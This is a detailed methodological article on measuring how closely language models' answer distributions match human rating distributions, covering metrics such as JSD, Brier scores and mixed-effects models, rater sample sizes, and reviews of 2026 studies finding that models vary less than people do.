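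Pooling is the right choice when only the total matters. For example, a researcher estimating what share of a million posts people would call hateful doesn't need the model to be right about each post. But a pooled score is not evidence that a model reproduces people's disagreement about particular items.

Averaging has the opposite fault. With twelve ratings on each side, the noise floor stays at about 0.12 bits however many items are averaged. Pooling 798 items gives 9,576 ratings on each side and, if the ratings are independent, reduces the noise to about 0.0002 bits (own calculation).

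Both faults come from the inequality. Pooling averages over items, which removes real differences and lowers the score. Sampling has the opposite effect. A population's shares are the average of the shares in all the samples it could produce, so two samples are on average further apart than their populations. Apart from chance variation, the true average per-item JSD therefore lies between the pooled score and the average of the measured per-item scores, so reporting both gives readers a range for it.

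### Grouping items by their median

Elangovan and colleagues propose *binned JSD* as a compromise for data with only a few ratings per item. It groups items by their median human rating, or by their most common human label if the labels have no order. Within each group, it pools the human ratings and the model ratings separately and computes the divergence between the two pools. It then averages the divergences, weighting each group by its number of items.

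| Item | Human ratings | Human median | Model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 2 |

Items A and B form one group, with human shares of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 and model shares of 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Item C forms the second group. Its human shares are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the model always answers 2. Their code returns 0.31 for the first group and 0.56 for the second, and the weighted average is 2/3 · 0.31 + 1/3 · 0.56 = 0.39.

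These values are Jensen-Shannon distances with natural logarithms, because the code calls SciPy's function with its default settings. The paper's formula gives the divergence in bits, which is 0.14 and 0.46 for the two groups and 0.25 overall. On the same data, the pooled JSD is 0.06 bits and the average per-item JSD is 0.31 (own calculation). The overall binned value falls between these two, as the inequality requires when every item has the same number of ratings.

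The method treats items with the same median as interchangeable. Suppose everyone rates one item 3, while half the people rate a second item 1 and the other half rate it 5. Both items have a median of 3. A model that swaps the two distributions gets a binned JSD of 0, although none of its ratings match any person's rating on either item. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that errors on particular items may not show up, for example when everyone answers 1 and the model answers 4.

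Binning also leaves some noise that more items can't remove, because the human ratings, not the model's, decide which group an item belongs to. If yes-or-no items all divide the population evenly and each has three raters, 75% of the human answers in the "yes" group are yes, because the group contains the items on which most raters happened to answer yes. A perfect model's ratings there are 50% yes, so it scores 0.049 bits, compared with 0.093 for the average per-item JSD against its exact probabilities (own calculation). With an even number of raters, the median can also be 3.5. The published code puts such an item in no group but still counts it in the total, which makes the score too low.

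Elangovan and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately by how much people agree. In one test, three experts and three model-based graders rated the coherence of 1,600 summaries. The graders' binned scores, where higher is worse, were 0.36 to 0.51 overall, 0.69 to 0.71 where the experts were unanimous, and 0.30 to 0.50 where the experts agreed least. A single average would not have shown that the graders did worst where the experts agreed most.

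Some of that contrast probably also comes from selection. Three raters all agree a quarter of the time on an item that divides the population evenly, and when they do, a perfect model would score 0.31 bits (own calculation). With enough raters, a researcher can avoid this by using some to sort the items and the others to score the model.

### Scoring one rating at a time

A *scoring rule* grades a predicted distribution against a single rating, so it doesn't need an estimate of the human distribution. It is *proper* if no other prediction has a better expected score than the population's true shares, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a worse one. The best-known example is the *Brier score*. For a prediction q and an observed rating y, it is

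B(q, y) = Σ [q(k) − 1(y = k)]², summed over the ratings k

where 1(y = k) is 1 if the rating is k and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the rating comes from a population with shares p, the expected score is

Σ [q(k) − p(k)]² + 1 − Σ p(k)²

The first sum is the squared distance between the model and the population. The rest measures how much people disagree and doesn't depend on the model. When two models are scored against the same ratings, the disagreement term cancels, so the difference between their average scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between their squared distances, even with one rating per item. One rating per item isn't enough to estimate a single model's distance, because human disagreement can't be separated from the model's error.

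Unlike the Brier score, JSD can favor the wrong model when each item has only one human rating. Suppose 70% of people would say yes to every item, model A predicts 70%, and model B predicts 80%. The expected Brier scores are 0.42 for A and 0.44 for B, and the difference of 0.02 is exactly B's squared distance from the population. But the expected JSD is 0.266 bits for A and 0.259 for B, so B appears closer (own calculation). Adding more items would not fix this error and would make it look more certain.

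The logarithmic score, −log q(y), is also strictly proper. Its average is the cross-entropy, which the LeWiDi shared tasks stopped using partly because it mixes the system's errors with the annotators' disagreement. This mixing doesn't matter when comparing two systems on the same ratings, but the score is still infinite if a system gives zero probability to a rating that an annotator chose.

With two or more ratings per item, the human part can be estimated too. The sum Σ p(k)² is the probability that two random people give the same rating, so the share of agreeing pairs among the raters estimates it without bias. If the model's distribution also comes from sampled answers, the same trick works for the model:

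squared distance = agreement between people + agreement between model answers − 2 · agreement between people and model

In the running example, 24 of the 66 pairs of people agree, all pairs of model answers agree, and a person agrees with a model answer 58% of the time. The estimated squared distance is 0.36 + 1 − 2 · 0.58 = 0.20, while computing it directly from the observed shares gives 0.25 (own calculation). The estimate for a single item is still unreliable and can be negative, but its noise averages to zero, so a mean over hundreds of items has no noise floor.

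This squared distance ignores the order of the ratings. The *ranked probability score* takes order into account by applying the Brier formula to cumulative shares. The corresponding distance is twice the average gap between a person and the model, minus the average gap between two people, minus the average gap between two model answers. The running example gives 2 · 0.67 − 1.00 − 0 = 0.33 scale points (own calculation). The model is on average closer to a person (0.67 points) than another person is (1.00) because it always gives the most common rating. The formula penalises this lack of variety.

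### One statistical model for all the items

An *ordinal mixed-effects model* combines items by estimating them together. It assumes that every rating comes from a position on a hidden continuous scale, which four cut points c₁ to c₄ divide into five ratings. A common version for item i and rater j is

log-odds of a rating of k or lower = c_k − (aᵢ + bⱼ + dᵢ · s)

Here aᵢ is how high people tend to rate item i, bⱼ is how high rater j tends to rate everything, and s is 1 for the language model's answers and 0 for people's. The term dᵢ is the language model's error on item i. The method treats the dᵢ as draws from a bell curve and estimates its mean and width. The mean shows whether the language model rates too high on average, and the width shows how much its errors differ from item to item.

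The estimates for single items then move towards the overall mean, especially for items with the weakest data. In the running example, the model's mean rating is 0.67 points too high, with a standard error of 0.28. Suppose the average error over all items is 0.2 points and the true errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined estimate of the error for this item is then about 0.45 points (own calculation, invented figures for the other items). A combined estimate is slightly biased for an unusual item, but on average it is more accurate than an estimate from the item's own twelve ratings alone.

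The benefit depends on the assumptions. The equation above describes only shifts up or down the scale, so it would miss a language model that always answers 3 where people divide between 1 and 5, unless the researcher adds a term for the spread of the answers. Even with that term, a single bell curve for each item fits poorly when raters split into opposing groups.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, provide some evidence on how common such camps are. They collected ratings from 0 to 5 of how similar two Chinese sentences are in meaning, then fitted mixtures of bell curves to the ratings of 2,000 contentious pairs, each rated 19 times. About 11% of the pairs needed a second curve with a weight of at least 0.2, and these pairs are of most interest in a study of disagreement.

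If the only question is whether the model differs from people on any item, a single overall test needs fewer assumptions. The researcher computes JSD or another statistic for each item, adds up the values, and finds the p-value by reshuffling the ratings within each item. Reshuffling across items would test the pooled distributions and could miss the model that reverses every answer. With 798 items and twelve ratings on each side, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average true divergence of 0.008 bits if all the ratings were independent (own calculation, chi-square approximation). A model with a divergence that small might be good enough for most purposes, so the study also needs to estimate how large the divergence is.

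### When the same people rate many items

Ratings usually aren't independent across items, because each person rates many items and people use the scale differently. If the same twelve people rate every item, adding items doesn't average out their habits in using the scale.

Suppose twelve people rate all 798 items. Their personal tendencies have a standard deviation of 0.5 scale points, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 1 point. Treating the 9,576 ratings as independent gives the overall mean a standard error of 0.011 points. The correct value is 0.145, about thirteen times as large, because the data include the personal tendencies of only twelve people (own calculation, invented figures).

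The usual remedy is to resample raters as well as items. The researcher draws items and raters separately, with replacement, and keeps every rating that each drawn rater gave to the drawn items. The spread of the score over many such data sets shows how much it would vary with other items and other raters. In the overall test, the researcher must also keep each rater's ratings together when reshuffling. If each person rated every item and the model produced twelve complete sets of answers, the researcher should exchange each person's full set of ratings with a full set from the model.

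Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They simulated two models by resampling real human ratings, and changed 30% of the second model's answers at random. They tested whether the first model came out closer to the human ratings, using different ways of resampling.

In DICES, a data set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety, ignoring who gave which rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 1,000 ratings in total, resampling whole raters gave a lowest p-value of 0.037 for the Jensen-Shannon distance, while drawing raters separately for each item gave 0.026. For accuracy against the majority label, with 5,000 ratings, the values were 0.045 and 0.019.

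The effect was larger in a set of social media comments, where each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 1,000 for the Jensen-Shannon distance, and from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy. These increases are approximate because the simulation tried only a few total numbers of ratings. With 20% of the answers changed instead of 30%, the requirement for the Jensen-Shannon distance also rose from 500 to 2,500.

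All of this requires data that show which ratings came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues note that public data sets often leave this out. If a study publishes only the counts for each item, readers can't check how far its conclusions depend on a few raters.

### How many raters one item needs

For a claim about a single item, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound gives a number of raters that is sufficient on any scale. For a margin of d at 95% confidence, a study needs

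n ≥ ln(40) / (2d²)

Twelve people give a margin of only 0.39. The table shows how many people smaller margins take and adds two related requirements (own calculation).

| Raters per item needed for | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This margin on one item | 47 | 185 | 738 |
| This margin on all of 798 items at once | 130 | 519 | 2,075 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size | 47 | 194 | 783 |

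The last row is for a yes-or-no item on which the model's probability is known to be 50%. For short scales, the bound gives more raters than necessary. Estimating a single share near one half with a margin of 10 points takes about 97 people, so a five-point item takes between 97 and 185. Halving the margin always takes about four times as many people.

Some of the much smaller rater counts in the literature come from studies of a different question. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 items from a language inference task. For each item, 100 annotators had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on the label shares from a random subset of the annotators, then tested it on other items against the label shares from all 100. The table shows how much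 of the improvement from training on 100 annotators' labels instead of the majority label remained when fewer annotators were used.

| Annotators per training item | Gain in Kullback-Leibler divergence | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |

Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain on the items people disagree about most. It needs more annotators than Kullback-Leibler divergence does, because entropy depends on the shares of the rarer labels, while the most common label dominates the divergence. In a second data set, on chatbot safety, three annotators gave 90% of the gain in Kullback-Leibler divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

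These figures concern training labels, and training averages the noise over 2,179 items. Every test item still had 100 annotators, so the figures do not show that ten raters are enough to *evaluate* a model. Kohli found that the entropy of an item's labels from 3, 10 and 20 annotators correlated at 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85 with the entropy from all 100. Even a model that predicted the 100-annotator entropy of every item exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.74 in a test with ten annotators per item.

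Another of Kohli's experiments shows the effect of a smaller test sample. A model trained on 80 of the annotators had an average divergence of 0.171 from the other 20, compared with 0.136 when training and testing both used all 100. Noise alone should raise the divergence by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats, which is 0.05 for 20 annotators and 0.01 for 100. The expected increase of 0.04 is close to the observed 0.035, if the scores are in nats. With ten annotators, the noise would be about 0.1, more than half of either score (own calculation).

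### More items or more raters

A study with many items can use fewer raters per item, but how many fewer depends on what it measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between items and raters, fitting their simulations to data on toxic comments, offensive language, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. As in the later study, the task was to distinguish between a model that matches people and a noisier copy of it.

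For accuracy against the majority label, one rater per item was usually best. For total variation, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result ranged from 250 to 1,000 across the five real data sets, and the lowest p-values came with 40 to 240 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that using as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible.

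That advice needs some care, because the best designs for total variation had only one to eight items (own calculation, dividing the totals by the raters per item). So few items can be enough in a simulation where the worse model differs only by random noise. But real models are often right about some items and badly wrong about others, and eight items would not represent 798 phrases. Pandita and colleagues say they didn't explore other kinds of error. They also simulated models that give sampled answers, not models whose probabilities the researcher can read directly.

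The benefit of extra raters isn't steady either. In one simulation based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 ratings, the better model won as follows.

| Raters per item | Items | By accuracy | By total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For total variation, the usual ten to thirty raters per item worked worst. One rater for each of 2,500 items did almost as well as 250 raters for each of ten items. On most of the real data sets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with five to eight raters per item, whereas the lowest p-values came with 40 to 240.

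The unbiased squared distance makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a study wants the average squared gap between the model's probability of yes and the population's share, and people divide evenly on every item. For a fixed number of independent ratings, the estimate is most precise with about

n = 1 + 0.35/σ

raters per item, where σ is the standard deviation of the true squared gaps across items. If the model is right on half the items and wrong by 32 percentage points on the other half, the best number is about eight. If the errors on that half are only 14 points, it is about 37 (own calculation). Large, uneven errors call for more items, and small errors call for more raters. Nobody knows σ before the study, but a pilot can give a rough value.

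Studies that only rank systems have even less need for repeated ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared one rating for each of n documents with two ratings for each of n/2, and found that single ratings gave consistently more stable rankings, which agrees with the results for accuracy. The comparison doesn't establish how many raters a study needs to estimate a distribution, because two ratings are far too few to show how opinion divides on a document.

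### Adding raters where people disagree

Items needn't all have the same number of raters. Wang and colleagues had four people rate each of 14,951 sentence pairs, then recruited 15 more for the 6,051 pairs on which the first four had differed most. In a trial on 200 pairs, extra raters hardly changed the average rating or its spread when the first four had agreed. When they had disagreed, the average and spread settled only at about 15 raters. This test of stability is much weaker than requiring a margin of 0.1 on every item, because it used averages over 100 pairs, in which the errors on single pairs partly cancelled.

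Choosing items this way also inflates the disagreement in the first ratings. The average standard deviation on the contentious pairs was 0.76 among the first four raters and 0.42 among the next fifteen. Some of the early disagreement was due to chance, and selecting pairs for disagreement favored those where chance had increased it. Combining all 19 ratings, as Wang and colleagues did, gives an average of 0.56. A study that measures disagreement would do better to use the first round only to choose the items and the second round to estimate their distributions.

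A language model can also help decide how many people should answer each question. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) combine model answers with human answers to estimate survey results. For each question they define A, the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's answers, and they recruit people in proportion to √A when all questions matter equally and cost the same. They predict A for new questions from earlier surveys. Compared with asking the same number of people each question and using no model answers, their method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in one data set and 10.5% in another, about the same as having a tenth more respondents.

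The best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the first data set and 40 of 133 in the second. The gains are for estimates such as a question's average answer, so they don't carry over directly to whole distributions. The rule also has a different purpose from evaluation. A researcher who sends most raters to the questions where the model is expected to be least useful has to reweight the questions before reporting an average score, or the model will look worse than it is.

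## What have such comparisons found about recent models?

Seven comparisons published in 2026 cover models released mostly between 2024 and mid-June 2026. Most find that a model's repeated answers to an item vary less than different people's answers do. Several also find that models are furthest from people on the items that divide people most. This second pattern is harder to establish than the lower variation, because sampling noise in the human ratings also grows with disagreement, as does the error of any model that always gives the same answer, even the best single answer.

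### Eight reasoning models on everyday likelihoods

Kamath and colleagues took their 210 items from an older test of common sense. Each question in that test describes a situation and either two possible causes or two possible effects, one more plausible than the other. They used only questions about effects and split each of 105 questions into two items, one for each effect. For example, for the situation "A drought occurred in the region", one item is about whether the crops perished and the other is about whether the water became contaminated.

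The 328 participants, all native English speakers, each rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide beside the slider matched ranges of numbers with phrases, such as 66 to 84 with "likely". Excluding people who failed attention checks left a median of 28 ratings per item. Participants took somewhat longer on items they disagreed about more (a rank correlation of 0.31), which suggests that some of the disagreement came from difficulty rather than carelessness. A test for more than one peak in the ratings found no item on which people split into distinct groups, though with 28 ratings it could easily miss a small group.

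The main analysis covers eight reasoning models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1 (January), Qwen3-235B Thinking (July), GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 (September), and Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.1 Fast (November). Each model rated every item 30 times at its default temperature, using the same guide to the scale. The prompt asked how likely the effect was rather than how people would rate it.

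The models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. Even GPT-5, which avoided the middle least, seldom answered close to 50. The researchers measured spread with *differential entropy*, a version of entropy for continuous ratings. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro's answers varied less than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's.

To provide a human baseline, 30 new participants rated 30 randomly chosen items under the same procedure. The Wasserstein distances between models and people were far larger than those between the two human groups. Pooling the answers of all eight models reduced the distance to people, but it was still larger than the distance between the two groups of people.

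Higher temperatures and personas did not produce human-like variation either. The researchers also compared low and high reasoning effort, and no model's median rating changed significantly on any of the 30 items. A model's repeated answers vary so little that 30 are enough to estimate its median precisely, which makes this null result more informative than one based on 30 people would be.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied even less. Its 30 answers to an item were typically all the same number. At the low and medium reasoning settings, its output was always ten tokens long, so it apparently answered without reasoning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the provider's software was responsible, and left Opus 4.6 out of the main analysis.

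### How well did the human ratings replicate?

Kamath and colleagues checked the human ratings in two rounds. The new participants rated the 30 items with the original wording, and another 30 people rated the same items with slightly different wording. The items' mean ratings correlated with the original means at 0.98 in the first round and 0.97 in the second, and two-sample KS tests found no significant difference on any item in either round.

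The KS tests are weak evidence of reproducibility. With 28 ratings against 30, D has to exceed about 0.36 to reject at the 5% level, so the two groups' cumulative distributions could differ by a third without a rejection. If 30 independent tests each had exactly a 5% error rate, at least one would reject 79% of the time even if both groups came from the same population (own calculation). None rejected, which also suggests that the test is conservative, as expected if many people chose the same round numbers. The correlations are stronger evidence, but only about the means, and they are high partly because the items range from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

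The Wasserstein distances between the two groups are more useful because they show how far apart two human samples of this size are. The noise in this distance is proportional to the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the expected distances are roughly as follows (own calculation, in points on the 100-point scale).

| Standard deviation of people's ratings | 28 people against 30 others | 28 people against a model that always gives the population median |
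|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 16 |

The values in both columns rise with disagreement. A model whose ratings don't vary has more than twice the distance of a second human group even when its median is right, so a large distance doesn't by itself show that the model's estimate of the likelihood is wrong.

### Twenty-six models on what is legally reasonable

Pooling models can hide how little each one varies. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. After removing outliers, they had 219 to 247 human answers per question. They also asked each of 26 models from 2024 and 2025, from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, every question 20 times, and combined the answers into one sample of roughly 500 per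 question.

They ran three tests on each question, with a Bonferroni correction for 25 questions within each kind of test. The *Brown-Forsythe test* checks whether the average distance between an answer and its own group's median is the same in both groups.

| Test | Difference it looks for | Significant questions out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-Forsythe | Unequal variation | 20 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Any difference in distribution | 23 |
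| Brunner-Munzel | One side tending to answer higher | 19 |

Sixteen questions showed significant differences on all three tests, and only two, on construction delays and a coworker's inappropriate comments, showed none. With samples this large, a D of 0.15 is enough for significance even after the correction (own calculation), and the significant values ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how large the differences are.

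The p-values are also too small, because the 20 answers from each model are not independent. At the extreme, if every model always repeats itself, the sample contains only 26 independent answers. D would then have to reach about 0.38 to be significant, which it does on 11 of the 25 questions (own calculation). The true number of significant questions lies between 11 and 23 if the models are independent of each other, which is doubtful for models from the same company.

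Patel and colleagues asked people and models how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for the models, and a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models generally track people's judgments and that no median is wildly different.

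The evidence on variation is also mixed. Nearly all the models gave a landlord's notice period as 24 hours. But across 22 questions, measured by typical distance from the median, the models varied less than people on 13, equally on four and more on five. On immigrant detention, that distance was 60 days for the models and 8 for people. Much of this difference reflects the models' higher median, which was 90 days compared with 10 for people. Relative to the median, the models varied less. The pooled sample also includes differences between models, so its variance is at least as large as the average variance within a single model. When the pool varies more than people do, that is therefore only weak evidence that any one model does.

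### Simulated people and requested distributions

Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini (July 2024) both to simulate individual respondents and to estimate the distribution of answers directly, on 84 political questions for each of 20 demographic groups. In 1,299 of the 1,680 cases (77.3%), the direct estimate was closer to the survey than the distribution of 20 simulated individuals. Its normalised Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.107 lower on average.

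The simulated individuals varied far too little, and often all 20 gave the same answer. Their standard deviation was on average 0.42 below that of real respondents. The distributions the model stated had a standard deviation 0.04 above that of real respondents on average, so they slightly exaggerated how much people disagree. On some questions where people nearly agreed, the identical simulated answers were closer to the human responses than the stated distribution was.

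Noise in the human data is negligible, since the groups average about 3,000 people. With only 20 simulated answers, though, even a perfect simulation would be off by 0.09 on average on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly (own calculation). This noise can't explain the result, because sampling from the right distribution would produce varied answers rather than 20 identical ones. The precision of the result is less certain. The researchers give an interval of 0.100 to 0.113 for the average improvement, which is narrow because it treats the 1,680 cases as independent. But the same 84 questions recur in all 20 groups, and if the model is wrong about a question for one group, it is probably wrong about it for similar groups.

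*When Synthetic Users Fail* finds the same contrast in four models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026. It uses 10 questions from an American survey of social attitudes and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in this sample. For each question, the models received the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents and gave either one answer per profile or a probability for each option. The table gives the average JSD between the models' overall distribution and the human one.

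| Survey | One answer per profile | Requested probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| American attitudes | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.232 to 0.382 | 0.037 to 0.130 |

The 0.130 score is from Llama 3.1 8B, which returned unusable output in 85% of cases. The other three models scored 0.046 or lower. The human distributions come from the full surveys, so sampling noise can't explain the difference between the columns.

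When the study's researchers ran the same prompt a second time on the American questions, at a temperature of 1, Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 1.1% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 2.6%. People with the same demographics disagree much more. A lookup table that predicts the most common answer among similar people was right only 59% of the time. Nearly all the variation in the two models' single answers therefore comes from differences between the profiles, which helps explain why the models exaggerate how well demographics predict opinions.

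No model beat the lookup table, even at guessing one person's answer, where a lack of variation is an advantage. Sonnet 4.6 matched the table's 59% accuracy on the American questions. On the World Values Survey, the models' single answers were right for 17% to 25% of people, compared with 39% for the table.

Chance inflates some of the demographic results, and the study's confidence intervals don't correct for this. With about 100 profiles per question and seven political categories, chance alone would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation (own calculation). The human figure comes from thousands of people and has almost no such bias. The bias is too small to explain the largest exaggerations, such as the 67% for confidence in banks. But this measure covers only the three American questions with ordered answers, and the median excess there was 3 to 10 percentage points,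 depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for a good part of it. A similar upward bias affects the gap between the highest and lowest demographic group, which was 2.3 times too large in Sonnet 4.6's answers to the American questions.

### A high overall score with a poor match

The study with the newest models is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which tested 37 models available by mid-June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The human data are the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their work and changes at their workplace. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job role, and filled in the whole questionnaire as each person.

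The overall score combines five comparisons and ranges from 0 to 1. One component, 1 minus the average JSD per item, makes up a quarter of the score. The rest depends on whether the model reproduces statistical relationships, such as correlations between items and differences between demographic groups. I calculated the JSD in the table from the published JSD component.

| Answers compared with the human data | Overall score | Average JSD per item |
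|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.004 |
| Real answers of 53 held-out people | 0.825 | 0.019 |
| Statistical simulation based on 163 other people | 0.824 | 0.015 |
| MiniMax M3, highest-ranked model | 0.814 | 0.287 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.789 | 0.278 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowest-ranked model | 0.586 | 0.251 |

The highest-ranked model's overall score is almost level with that of the held-out people, but its JSD from the human distributions is about 15 times theirs. The lowest-ranked model has a lower JSD than the highest-ranked one. The ranking depends heavily on one component, which measures whether attitudes to change are linked to work performance through engagement. MiniMax M3 reproduced this link almost exactly, while Sonnet 4.6 overstated it so much that it scored zero on that component.

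The held-out people's JSD of 0.019 is about what sampling noise would produce for a group of 53. For 100 simulated people, noise would produce a JSD of about 0.011 (own calculation). The lowest JSD of any model was 0.10, for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, so noise explains only a small part of the models' mismatch with human ratings.

Neither human score is quite the right ceiling for the overall measure. The 53 held-out people score lower because their sample is smaller than the models' 100, while the score for the 100 real respondents is raised by their being part of the data they are compared with. The statistical simulation is a fairer comparison, because it also generates 100 sets of answers and uses none of the answers it is meant to reproduce. It uses only the distributions and correlations in other people's answers, without a language model, and it scored higher than all 37 models.

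The models also used less of the scale. Within one questionnaire, the standard deviation of the answers averaged 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. A simple classifier could tell any model's questionnaires from people's, scoring at least 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not find that models generally exaggerate demographic differences, which seems to contradict *When Synthetic Users Fail*. When they changed only whether a profile described a manager, the models' answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. Part of the conflict comes from the measures. A share of explained variation depends on how much answers vary within each group, so a model with the right difference between groups but too little variation within them will still seem to exaggerate.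 But *When Synthetic Users Fail* also found gaps between groups that were too large in absolute terms, so the topics and profiles probably matter too.

### Moral dilemmas that divide people

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, sorted 1,618 dilemmas by how much people agreed on them. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and each had an average of 32 human judgments. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The single models closest to people were GPT-4o mini and o1, both from 2024, and o3-mini, from January 2025. Their share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by 25 percentage points on average. Pooling the answers from all the models reduced this difference to 22 points.

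Where at least 90% of people agreed, the models were close to them. Where people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the combined models. The study has no second group of people for comparison, but the noise expected from 32 human judgments and 32 model answers can be calculated. The table also shows a model that always gives the majority verdict (own calculation, in percentage points).

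| People who give the majority verdict | Average gap for a perfect model | Average gap for a model that always gives the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 5 |
| 75% | 9 | 25 |
| 55% | 10 | 45 |

Noise grows with disagreement, but only to about 10 points, so it can't explain a gap of 34. A lack of variation in the models' verdicts can explain it. If people split evenly, a 34-point gap means that the model gives one of the two verdicts 84% of the time. The models could identify the majority view of every dilemma and still show this pattern, so it isn't evidence that they understand divisive dilemmas less well.

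Another possible cause of the gap is that people judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to remove signs of the forum. In a separate test, readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the facts of the story, but this doesn't show they would judge the behaviour the same way. The forum's commenters are also volunteers, who may not represent even the forum's readers.

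Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by changing the prompt. For each answer, they gave the model a few moral values, drawn at random according to how often people mention them when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 points, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the average fell from 24 to 11. The models can produce more varied verdicts when the prompt supplies the variation. The 5-point gap is suspiciously low, however, since even a perfect model would average about 10 points on such dilemmas with this many judgments.

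### Emotions, with three to five annotators

Inoshita and colleagues report the same pattern for emotions, but they had too few annotators per comment to rule out noise. Three to five people labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments with one or more of 28 categories. Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Qwen3-8B (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and GPT-5.4 mini (2026) each labelled every comment 40 times at a mixture of temperatures. For all four models, JSD was lowest where the annotators agreed completely and highest where no two shared a label.

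A perfect model, one that gives the exact population shares, would show a similar rise. Suppose six emotions are equally common in the population's judgments of a comment, and three annotators each choose a different one. The perfect model's JSD is then 0.31 bits. With four annotators it is 0.19, and with five it is 0.09, if they all choose different emotions. If 90% of people would choose one emotion and all three annotators choose it, the JSD is only 0.05 (own calculation). The researchers' comparison model, a smaller language model trained on this kind of data, showed the same rise.

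The four models' results are more informative for comments on which all the annotators chose the same emotion. Their average JSDs on these comments were between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained model. Noise can't produce values that high on such comments, so the four models were often wrong even where people agreed, unlike the models in the moral study.

The researchers also tested whether a model's answers varied more on comments that people disagreed about. The rank correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24. With so few annotators, even a perfect model would fall well short of 1, but the trained model reached 0.47, so a higher correlation was possible. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the JSD of every model, by 0.02 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.09 for Qwen3-8B, but none came close to the trained model's 0.30 at any temperature.

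### Disagreement or the middle of the scale?

The replication by Kamath and colleagues is the best check on whether noise causes the pattern. All eight of their models were furthest from people on items with medium likelihoods, where people disagreed most. The new group of participants was about equally far from the original raters on all kinds of items. Noise must have added a little to the distances on divisive items, but if it were the main cause, the new group's distances would also have been clearly larger on those items. This check covers only 30 of the 210 items, and only some of those 30 are in the middle of the scale.

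Their results also show that the models' lack of variation explains only part of the difference between their ratings and people's. The models' medians matched people's near the ends of the scale but not in the middle, while the new participants' medians matched throughout. Lack of variation alone would not cause this mismatch, since a model that always gave the human median would vary too little but have no error in its median.

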